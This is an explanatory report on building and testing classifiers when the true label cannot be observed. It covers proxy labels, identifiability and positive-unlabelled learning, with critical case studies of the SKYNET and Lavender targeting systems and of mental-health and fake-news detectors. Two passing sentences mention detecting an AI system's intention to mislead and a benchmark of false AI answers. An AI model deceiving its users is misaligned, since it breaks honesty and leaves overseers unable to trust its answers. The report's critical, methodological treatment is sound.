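# Training and validating classifiers when the true label can never be observed

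## What it means that a true label cannot be observed

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program fitted to data, that sorts cases into categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually build a classifier by collecting past cases, labelling each with its category, and adjusting the program until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on labelled cases that they held back from training. This works only if somebody can find out the right label. A person can usually do that for spam by reading the email. But governments, hospitals and companies also want to detect things that nobody can observe, such as secret membership of an armed group, depression, or an AI system's intention to mislead. People build classifiers for these categories too, and publish accuracy figures.

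### Terms

A classifier's target category is what it is meant to detect; psychologists call it the construct. The true label of a case is whether it belongs to that category, regardless of whether anyone can find out. A proxy label is an observable stand-in for the true label. Google's *Datasets*, a page of training material for programmers, gives the example of a company that wants to post helmet coupons to bicycle owners. The company has no record of who owns a bicycle, so it uses a record of who recently bought one. That record includes some people who gave the bicycle away and misses many owners who bought theirs years ago. Proxies also stand in for much vaguer things. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care.

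In this report, ground truth means labels that people trust enough to use as the standard in a test. Practitioners often use the phrase more loosely. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth* (2026), for example, defines it as the label attached to each training example, which would make any proxy ground truth once it is used as a training label.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the target category, is 1%. A classifier flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent payments, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It does not flag 9,702 of the 9,900 honest payments, so its specificity is 0.98. Of the 288 payments it flags in total, 90 are fraudulent, so its precision is 31%. Precision depends on the base rate. If fraud were ten times as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 83%.

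Most classifiers give each case a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.9, a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one nine times in ten. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the negative cases tend to score higher than the positive ones.

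In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its exact value. The share of payments that the bank's classifier flags is identifiable from the bank's logs, but the share that are fraudulent is not, however many years the logs cover, unless something else connects flags to frauds.

### Why the label is missing

Four quite different situations go under the word "unobservable", and they differ in what more effort could achieve.

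Sometimes the true label is known to somebody, but not to the person building the classifier. One example is covert membership of an armed group, which analysts have tried to detect with the American system SKYNET and the Israeli system Lavender. The members know, and so does whoever keeps the membership list. Another example, from Yang (2026), *Valid GMM Inference with Non-parametrically Generated Discrete Type*, is whether a Texas student ranked in the top tenth of their high-school class. The school knows, but researchers see eligibility for automatic admission only for students who applied to a public college in the state. With more effort, researchers can get labels like these from an informer, a captured document or a transcript, but this costs money, and the cases they manage to label may not resemble the rest.

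In other cases, the event that would settle the label never happened. A defendant whom a judge holds in jail until trial will be at the trial, because guards bring him. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studied Pennsylvania court records in which 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. A classifier trained on those records as they stand would treat jailed defendants as extremely reliable. The true label is whether the defendant would have failed to appear if released, which no document records and the defendant himself may not know.

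Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 cases to test five ways of handling the missing labels of jailed defendants. The first kept the recorded labels, which assumes that every jailed defendant would have come to court. The second assumed that none of them would. Of the other three, one dropped the jailed defendants, one dropped them and gave extra weight to released defendants who resembled them, and one gave them labels copied from the most similar released defendants. Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can verify. Scores on the released defendants, whose behaviour is on record, differed little between methods. With XGBoost, a widely used type of model, the first two methods scored 10.61 and 10.56 on a correlation scale from -100 to 100, although their assumptions contradict each other. The gap was wider for another type of model, at 11.37 against 9.79. The models' predicted risks,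 however, varied considerably with the method.

More effort cannot recover the label of a past defendant, but it can provide information about groups. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) sets bounds on how much misconduct a whole group of defendants would have committed had judges released them all. A court could also release people whom it would once have jailed and record what they do, but this would provide labels only for the new defendants.

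Intent, depression and deception are harder to categorize. They are ordinarily thought of as present states that everyone except the person in them has to infer from what that person says and does. The accepted standard for depression is an interview by a clinician, according to *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025), and people's own reports of having had a diagnosis agree only modestly with such interviews. Even in an interview, the clinician infers depression from the person's answers. A second interview, a talk with relatives or six months of follow-up would improve that inference but would not make it an observation.

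*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height as its simple case. If a ruler's errors average out to zero, the average of repeated measurements converges on a person's true height, and the ruler itself can be checked against an object of known length. An interview for depression can't be checked this way, because the only people available to check it against are those an earlier interview identified as depressed. A brain scan, or a reading of an AI system's internal activity, would have the same problem, since someone would first have to match the readings to cases labelled on other grounds. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" when they discuss whether an inference from such measurements to the true label is justified.

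Other true labels cannot be observed because the category has no settled boundary. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two annotators who judge whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes twice, the other says no twice, and each stands by the answer on later review. Neither has made a mistake that a third annotator could correct. Asking a thousand more annotators would show how opinion divides, which is useful, but it would not determine the label. Someone has to decide what counts as offensive, for example by ruling that a remark is offensive if most members of a named panel object to it. The label can then be observed, but it applies to a category that the ruling created.

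Such rulings are common and easy to miss. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the documentation for COMPAS, a score used in the US justice system to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are on file, but this definition leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest and counts the arrest of an innocent person as recidivism.

One task can involve several of these situations at once. For example, deciding whether a man is a member of an armed group can involve both a hidden fact (whether he pays dues to it) and a question about the boundary (whether paying dues makes him a member).

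### Testing a classifier on its own proxy

A developer who cannot get true labels will usually train a classifier on a proxy and then test it on the same proxy, because no other labels are available. The test measures only how well the classifier reproduces the proxy, so a classifier can score perfectly and still be wrong about the target category.

Take a population of 100,000 people with a base rate of 2%, so that 2,000 of them belong to the target category. The proxy has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, which sounds respectable. It marks 1,600 of the 2,000 true positives. It also marks 5% of the other 98,000 people, which is 4,900. Now train a classifier that copies the proxy exactly. In testing it agrees with every label and scores 100%. Its precision with respect to the target category is

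$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.016}{0.065} \approx 0.25.$$

About three in four of the people it flags do not belong to the target category, and it misses 400 who do.

The same test would give a better classifier a low score. Suppose another classifier identified all 2,000 true positives and nobody else. It would flag only 1,600 of the 6,500 people whom the proxy marks, so the developer would record a sensitivity of 0.25 and reject it. Less extreme cases can occur in practice, because a classifier trained on faulty labels is sometimes more accurate than the labels if their errors follow no pattern it could learn. A test against those labels counts every such improvement as a mistake.

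More data of the same kind would not expose the problem either. A larger sample would show the developer only that the proxy marks 6.5% of people. That rate is consistent with the example, but also with a perfect proxy and a base rate of 6.5%, or with a population that has no true positives and a proxy that marks 6.5% of people in error. Precision is therefore not identifiable from these data. The 25% in the example was calculated from an assumed base rate, sensitivity and specificity, which a real developer would have to get from another source.

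Developers can check an ordinary proxy on past cases for which they have both the proxy and the real outcome. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Meta does this. Where true labels are never available, no such cases exist. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into a measurement step, in which the developer decides how the proxy relates to the target category, and a prediction step, in which the developer fits a program to predict the outcome of the first step. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because the target is missing from the held-out data as well. Many developers take the measurement step without noticing it, by using the labels they have, and so assume that the proxy and the true label are the same. The paper recommends a thought experiment, the "Oracle Test", in which developers ask what worries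 would remain if a model predicted the proxy with perfect accuracy. In the 2% example, nearly all of them would remain.

In Virus-MNIST, a collection of malware files, for example, the "family" labels are the output of k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items without using their true categories. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports that running k-means again on the raw files recovers 77% of the labels. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore mostly evidence that a classifier has learned to reproduce the k-means grouping.

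Fake news detection is a subtler example. A widely used collection pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from one newswire, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The label records who published an article and is used as a proxy for whether it is true. Classifiers score around 99% on this collection. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, built one that used only the subject heading, and it made no errors because the two groups of articles have no headings in common. Verma then removed the headings, the newswire's name and the duplicate articles, and a simple model still did almost as well using writing style. On a separate benchmark of short political claims, all three models Verma tried had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. Some of that drop must come from the change from whole articles to single claims, but a model that had learned to distinguish true from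 false should have done better. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a benchmark for detecting false answers by AI systems, where surface features of the answer, without the question, predict the labels with an AUC of about 0.97.

A study of depression shows how changing only the label can change a classifier's measured performance. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, collected tweets from 1,006 people who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. When they defined depression by the presence of certain keywords in the tweets, a model using the tweets as input reached an AUC of 0.83. When they defined it by the questionnaire, the AUC was 0.57. The questionnaire is also a proxy, but its answers do not come from the model's input text. According to the review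 *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection*, weak labels like the keyword-based one remain common in this field, and few studies test on independent data.

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three popular proxies for schizophrenia on people whom clinicians had examined. They trained a separate model on each proxy and a fourth on clinical diagnoses.

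| Label used for training | AUC against the same kind of label | AUC on clinically examined people |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support account on Twitter | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Says on Twitter that they have the diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Says so, and psychiatrists judge the statement genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The proxy that scored best against its own labels did worst on patients. The figures in the last column are uncertain because they come from only 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers. The comparison also favours the fourth model, because nearly all the clinical group's posts came from Facebook, while the three proxy models had learned from Twitter. The words that the first model relied on are better evidence of what went wrong. "Mental health", "help" and "illness" counted strongly towards schizophrenia. Swearing counted against it, and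 the model classed one patient who swore a great deal as healthy. The followers of a support account are likely to include carers, clinicians and charities, and the model had apparently learned to recognise people who talk about mental health.

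## Categories defined by analysts in two intelligence systems

Ernala and colleagues could find the faults in their proxies for schizophrenia because they also had data on people whom clinicians had examined. Agencies that look for members of a covert group rarely have comparable data. Their analysts decide who counts as a known member, and the agencies train a classifier on those decisions, then use further judgements by analysts as evidence that it works. Two such systems are known in enough detail to examine: SKYNET, through leaked American documents, and Lavender, through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence officers.

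### SKYNET's seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built SKYNET to search bulk phone records from Pakistan for suspicious patterns. The agency used it partly to look for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a slide presentation that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an early experiment. The analysts had metadata (where a phone was and whom it called, but not what anyone said) for about 55 million phones. Seven phones were listed as belonging to couriers, and the analysts wanted to find others whose users had similar travel, contacts and daily routines.

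They had no list of phones known not to belong to couriers, so they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This is a simple form of PU learning, whose mathematics the next section explains. The assumption is reasonable for the sample as a whole, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include only about two of them.

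To test a method, the analysts trained it on six of the seven courier phones and scored the seventh, repeating this until each phone had been held out once. They then found the cut-off at which the method missed half of the couriers (a sensitivity of 0.5) and measured the share of random phones that scored above it. This share is the false alarm rate, or one minus the specificity. Their first method compared each phone with the average of the known couriers, and its false alarm rate was 20% at best. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lowered the rate to 0.18%.

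To get more training cases, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", picked out the mobile phones mentioned in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%. The new labels were much weaker than the original seven. A phone could qualify because a report used "courier" about somebody else. The classifier also measures travel, so the analysts were partly choosing examples that fitted the pattern they then trained it to find.

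| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Same rate applied to 55 million phones | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 1/23,000 | 0.64 (expected) |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1/14 | 21 |

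The analysts gave no estimate of how many couriers there were, so precision is unknown. If there were 1,000 and the better classifier found half of them, it would flag 500 couriers along with 4,400 other people, for a precision of 10%. With 100 couriers, precision would be about 1%. The 4,400 is uncertain because the false alarm rate of 0.008% is based on only eight phones out of 100,000. From chance alone, the number of false alarms in the whole population could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

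Mean reciprocal rank measures how close the known couriers are to the top of the list. A phone in first place counts as 1, one in second place as 1/2 and one in tenth place as 1/10, and these values are averaged. The average got worse when the analysts added the extra phones, although the false alarm rate improved more than twentyfold. This can happen easily with seven cases. Suppose that in the first experiment the best four courier phones, each ranked separately against the random phones, came 2nd, 6th, 30th and 181st. In the second they came 7th, 8th, 9th and 9th, and the other three were far down the list both times. These invented ranks reproduce both false alarm rates and both averages. The false alarm rate depends on the fourth phone's rank, while the average in the first experiment depends mostly on the top two. The NSA's summary slide lists both false alarm rates but only one mean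 reciprocal rank, "~1/10", which matches the experiment without the extra phones.

The miss rate is even less certain. With only seven phones, a miss rate of 50% must mean three or four misses. If the seven were a random sample of all couriers, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would be 10% to 82% with three misses, and 18% to 90% with four. But they were probably not a random sample. Couriers known to an agency may well be the ones who were careless with their phones, and couriers who never carry a phone do not appear in the data at all.

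The best-known criticism of SKYNET is only partly right. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the website Ars Technica that the assessment was worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it used for training. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated the remark and added that the system did not appear to have been tested on new data. In fact, the analysts did test it on new data for the courier phones, because they held each one out. The slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 random phones used for training were also used for testing. If they were, Ball's objection applies to the false alarm rate, because a random forest tends to give low scores to cases it was trained on as negatives. Ball's later comments to SC Magazine are sounder. He said that the random forest is a good algorithm,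 but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

The analysts saw that their results depended heavily on the choice of negatives. In initial experiments, their first method had an error rate of 10–20%, but it did much worse when they compared couriers' phones only with phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. The earlier comparison presumably included many phones that were easy to tell apart from a courier's.

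### Agreement with earlier suspicion

The analysts also scored all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", or under surveillance by the agency, whereas a random 500 would have included 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does show that the classifier had found something that interests intelligence analysts. But an agency tasks a phone because somebody suspects its user of something, not necessarily of carrying messages for al-Qaeda. The random rate implies that about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were tasked, surely far more than there were couriers. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, reported that the visible part of the list included people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh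 Extremist".

The number of tasked phones rose from 5 to 21 when the analysts added training cases from intelligence reports. Phones that appear in such reports are more likely to be under surveillance, so the classifier may have become better at predicting which phones analysts pick. Some of the 21 may also have been training cases, unless the analysts removed those before scoring. The analysts could not tell from the experiment whether the other 479 phones belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers.

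The analysts thought that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Their slide lists his number on a US terrorism watch list and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and his work required travel and contacts that could look much like a courier's. The Intercept noted that the watch-list number indicated an intelligence file that predated the SKYNET result. The slides contain no evidence that he belonged to either group, and the NSA declined to explain the claim.

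The classifier and the watch list therefore agreed about Zaidan, but his reporting could have caused both results. It may also have prompted a third accusation. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said Syrian state television called him an al-Qaeda member soon after he reported from a rebel stronghold in 2012.

In files found in his house after his death, bin Laden called Zaidan "brother", but discussed him as a journalist whose documentary al-Qaeda should influence only indirectly, and worried that somebody might be tracking him. This suggests that Zaidan was an outsider whom al-Qaeda found useful. One could still defend the SKYNET result by defining a courier as anyone who passes on al-Qaeda's messages, since Zaidan received several of bin Laden's tapes and Al Jazeera broadcast them. Under that definition, the classifier was right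 about him even if the watch list was wrong. More phone records would not help analysts decide which definition to use.

Defenders of the programme can fairly reply that this was an experiment. The last slide describes the results as preliminary, with much still to be done. Another of the NSA's *SKYNET* presentations lists courier models among many other items, including simpler signs such as frequent changes of SIM card. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that officials probably did not choose targets for drone strikes from such scores alone, and that the scores were more likely one source of intelligence among several. This is a good answer to the accusation that an algorithm decided whom to kill, but it does not make the scores more accurate. The other sources could correct them only where those sources did not rely on the same phone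 records.

### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence unit of the Israeli military. In 2023 the head of its data science and AI centre, identified only as Colonel Yoav, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a tool for finding "dangerous individuals". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the unit starts with "original subgroups", works out their close personal connections, calculates relevant features and ranks the results. As he described it, this is PU learning, with the known members as positives and everyone else unlabelled. He said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day war of May 2021. According to Ynet's report at the time of the talk, the system had picked out leaders of rocket units from a large pool of known militants. That is an easier problem than finding militants in a whole population, because everyone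 in the pool was already thought to be a militant.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes an attempt at the harder problem. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They said that a system called Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. B., a senior officer, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Lavender was therefore used mainly to find junior operatives, the members of whom the army had the fewest confirmed examples.

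Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so it had police officers, rescue workers and officials as well as fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. A classifier trained on such cases will tend to give high scores to people who communicate as civil servants do. The officers reported that Lavender mistakenly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that an operative once owned.

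The definition also changed during the war. B. said that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that broader definitions brought in police and civil defence staff. Another officer wondered whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or someone who had left. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution in The National (2024) because the Israeli military had not given outsiders access to its systems. He argued that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. A loose definition of "operative" in the training data would be one such rule.

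The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that reports of AI systems autonomously selecting targets are completely false. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. It says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. It also says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he appears in it. Under its rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander must decide on each strike individually. The IDF also says that such tools make mistakes less likely. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied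 using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

Colonel Yoav's ranking of people sounds like a prediction of that sort, but the press reports of his talk do not name the tool, and it may not have been Lavender. The two sides also disagree about how officers checked targets. B. said officers spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, only to make sure it was a man, whereas the military says its rules require an independent examination. Both could be true if officers did not follow the rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises a later New York Times investigation, which reported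 that some misidentifications by the unit's AI tools led to civilian casualties. The tools' error rate cannot be estimated from individual cases like these.

### What a spot check can show

The only accuracy figure reported for Lavender is 90%. According to +972 Magazine, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The staff judged 90% of the selections correct. Since everyone in the sample had been flagged, this is an estimate of precision. If the sample contained 400 people, the sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way, so the sample's size is not the main weakness.

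A bigger problem is that +972 Magazine is inconsistent about what the checkers counted as correct. It describes the result as 90% accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. An employee of a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas in some sense, so if the checkers accepted affiliation, the share of people in the military wing could have been well below 90%.

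The checkers also needed information about each person, and much of it probably came from the same intelligence that Lavender used. Suppose an operative gives his phone to his brother, and Lavender flags the brother because of the phone's history. An analyst who opens the file sees the same history and confirms the flag. The military's description of Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects to analysts, shows how a check could reuse the same evidence. The analyst examines each suggestion using the sources behind it, and additional information to the extent that other sources are relevant.

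Such a check can catch bad inferences from good data, such as when Lavender gives a high score to a man whose file plainly shows that he is a paramedic, but it will usually miss errors in the data itself. Suppose 280 of 400 flagged people are operatives, and the checkers confirm all of them, along with 80 of the other 120 whose files are misleading. They would report a precision of 90% (360 of 400) when the true figure was 70%. Checkers could also understate precision by rejecting real operatives whose files were thin. The sample alone cannot show which error occurred. A useful test would be to mix people with low scores into the sample without telling the checkers. If they confirmed many of those people too, their confirmations would be weak evidence that anyone in the sample was an operative.

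The army may have had a partial check that did not depend on the files. Officers listened for a man's voice because they assumed the military wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant the target was probably a mistake. If a phone had passed to someone else at random, the new user would be a woman about half the time. The number of women found would then give a rough estimate of how many men had been flagged by the same kind of mistake and had passed the check. +972 Magazine does not report how many women were found.

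The 90% figure might not hold for later targets either. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. Lowering the threshold normally reduces precision because it adds people about whom the evidence is weaker.

Suppose, though, that the 90% figure was right for all 37,000 people. Then 3,700 of them were not operatives, which is about 0.16% of the non-operatives in Gaza. That false alarm rate is close to the 0.18% in SKYNET's first random forest experiment, where nearly everyone flagged would have been innocent. The share of flagged people who were innocent would be much lower in Gaza because the base rate was higher. The Israeli military says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants among Gaza's 2.3 million people, while al-Qaeda's couriers used a tiny fraction of the 55 million phones.

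Even then, nobody could work out from the check how many operatives Lavender missed, because the checkers looked only at people it had flagged. It would have found 33,300 operatives, giving a sensitivity of 95% if there were 35,000 in all, or 56% if there were 60,000. The check would give 90% in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the army would have to examine people Lavender did not flag. With 60,000 operatives, a random sample of 400 unflagged residents would contain about five of them. Checkers who wrongly confirmed 1% of the others would add another four, so the estimate would be nearly useless without a much larger sample and a far more reliable way to identify operatives.

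## Learning from known positives and unlabelled cases

Like the SKYNET analysts, many developers outside intelligence work have known positives but no known negatives. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Someone who clicks on an advertisement was interested in it, but some of the people who didn't click may have been interested too. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) surveys the PU learning methods for such data.

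The simplest method is to treat every unlabelled case as negative. This was reasonable for SKYNET's random phones because couriers are so rare. When positives are common, many of the supposed negatives are really positives, and the classifier learns to reject cases it should accept. Better methods account for the hidden positives, but they rely on assumptions about how the labelled positives were chosen and how much positives and negatives overlap.

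### Training without negatives

Let $x$ stand for the features of a case, such as a phone's travel pattern or a patient's test results, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. Positives have one distribution of features, $p_+(x)$, and negatives have another, $p_-(x)$. The population is a mixture of the two:

$$p(x) = \pi\, p_+(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_-(x).$$

The unlabelled cases are a sample from the mixture, and the known positives are ideally a sample from $p_+$. We have no sample from $p_-$, but we can work it out by subtraction if we know $\pi$, $p_+$ and the mixture.

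Training uses the same subtraction. A training program adjusts a classifier $f$ to reduce its average penalty, or risk. Write $\ell_+$ for the penalty that $f$ would incur on a case if the case were positive, and $\ell_-$ for the penalty if it were negative. The risk is

$$R(f) = \pi\, E_+[\ell_+] + (1-\pi)\, E_-[\ell_-],$$

where $E_+$ is an average over positives and $E_-$ an average over negatives. The known positives provide the first term. The second seems to require negatives. But the average of $\ell_-$ over the whole population is itself a mixture,

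$$E[\ell_-] = \pi\, E_+[\ell_-] + (1-\pi)\, E_-[\ell_-],$$

so the missing term equals $E[\ell_-] - \pi E_+[\ell_-]$. Substituting this into the risk gives

$$R(f) = \pi\, E_+[\ell_+ - \ell_-] + E[\ell_-].$$

Everything on the right is an average over positives or over the whole population. Replacing these averages with sample averages gives the unbiased risk estimator, which is correct on average over repeated samples if $\pi$ is right and the known positives are representative.

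For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, the base rate is 10%, and a classifier flags 80% of the known positives and 12.5% of the population. Correct flags then make up 8% of the population (80% of the 10% who are positive), so the remaining flags, on 4.5% of the population, are false alarms. The classifier also misses the other fifth of the positives, or 2% of the population. Its total error rate is therefore 6.5%, which we can calculate without identifying any negatives.

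In small samples, the estimated false alarm rate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true error rate, because it is calculated as a difference between two averages. This can happen when a large neural network memorises the known positives and rejects nearly everything else, including the hidden positives. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a method called nnPU, which was designed to reduce this overfitting by keeping the estimate from going negative.

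An older family of methods avoids the formula by searching the unlabelled cases for reliable negatives. In the "spy" technique, which Bekker and Davis describe, the developer hides some known positives, the spies, among the unlabelled cases and trains a classifier to separate the remaining positives from that pool. Any unlabelled case that scores below every spy counts as a reliable negative, and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on these and the known positives. This works if all positives resemble the labelled ones, because a positive of an unfamiliar kind will score below the spies and be treated as a negative in training.

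### How the positives came to be labelled

The risk estimator uses the known positives to represent all positives. The assumption that justifies this is SCAR, "selected completely at random", under which every positive has the same chance $c$ of being labelled, whatever its features. It follows that

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c \, P(\text{positive} \mid x).$$

This simplifies PU learning. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled cases from unlabelled ones. If it estimates each case's probability of being labelled well, it will also rank cases correctly by how likely they are to be positive. Dividing its output by $c$, the share of positives that are labelled, gives the probability that a case is positive. For example, if a quarter of positives are labelled and a case has a 20% chance of being labelled, its chance of being positive is 80%.

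It also matters where the unlabelled cases came from. In the two-sample setting, the positives come from one source and the unlabelled cases are a separate random sample of the population. SKYNET's data were of this kind. In the one-sample setting, there is a single random sample, in which somebody has labelled some of the positives. A hospital's records, with some patients diagnosed, are an example. Taking the labelled positives out of the sample lowers the base rate among the cases that remain to

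$$\bar\pi = \frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1-c\,\pi}.$$

If 30% of patients have a disease and doctors have diagnosed half of them, then 17.6% of the undiagnosed patients have it.

The risk estimator above assumes that the unlabelled cases represent the population, which is true only in the two-sample setting. Wang and colleagues found that researchers had usually tested such methods on one-sample data without adjusting for the difference. The methods did worse as more positives were labelled, although extra labels ought to help. The remedy is to put the labelled positives back among the unlabelled cases when averaging over the population. This raised the basic estimator's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% on a standard collection of small photographs, and from 66.2% to 77.2% on a harder task with the same photographs.

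### Why the data leave the base rate open

The estimator requires a value for $\pi$, which PU data do not supply. If 1% of a sample is labelled, the base rate could be 2%, with half the positives labelled, or 10%, with a tenth labelled.

Looking at the features helps only a little. Suppose that 60% of the labelled cases travel often, compared with 12% of the whole sample. Under SCAR, 60% of all positives must travel often. Each row of this table fits the data perfectly:

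| Base rate | Share of positives labelled | Share of negatives who travel often |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 5% | 0% |

The base rate must be at least 1%, the share already labelled, and at most 20%, because a higher rate would require more than 12% of the sample to travel often. A larger sample would not narrow this range, so the base rate is not identifiable. Richer features could lower the upper limit, but any base rate between the limits would still fit the data.

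Some programs estimate a single base rate from PU data, but this requires an extra assumption. Bekker and Davis list four such assumptions, from strongest to weakest. If any of them holds, the true base rate is the highest one that fits the data, which would be 20% here.

The strongest assumption is that the classes are separable, meaning that no positive has the same features as any negative. The hidden positives are then the unlabelled cases that look like the labelled positives. The assumption fails if, for example, a lorry driver makes the same trips as a courier.

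The classes can overlap, though, as long as some part of the feature space contains only positives. The share of cases labelled in that region equals $c$, and the base rate follows from it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of finding commercial web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is certain to be commercial. Some methods require specific feature values to define the region (the second assumption on the list), while others allow any function of the features to define it (the third). A developer who wants to detect depression this way has to assume that some combination of words or habits occurs only in depressed people.

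Irreducibility, the weakest assumption, is that no subgroup of the negatives has features distributed exactly like those of the positives. It can hold even when there is no pure region. For example, if positives and negatives form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, both occur everywhere, but the ratio of negatives to positives approaches zero far out on the positive side.

The irreducibility assumption can easily be false for a covert category. Suppose that 1% of people are couriers, and 5% of everyone else are travelling traders whose phone records have the same distribution as the couriers'. The highest base rate that fits the data is then about 6%, and a program that assumes irreducibility will estimate 6% and treat the traders as couriers. No amount of PU data could reveal the error, because a population in which 6% of people really were couriers would produce the same records.

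Evidence against the assumption has to come from elsewhere. True labels for a small random sample would be enough, but they can't be obtained when the category is unobservable. An outside estimate of the base rate would also help. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that a researcher with insurance records can use figures from the medical literature for how common diabetes is. This works because doctors can find undiagnosed diabetics by testing people, but there is no comparable figure for secret members of an armed group.

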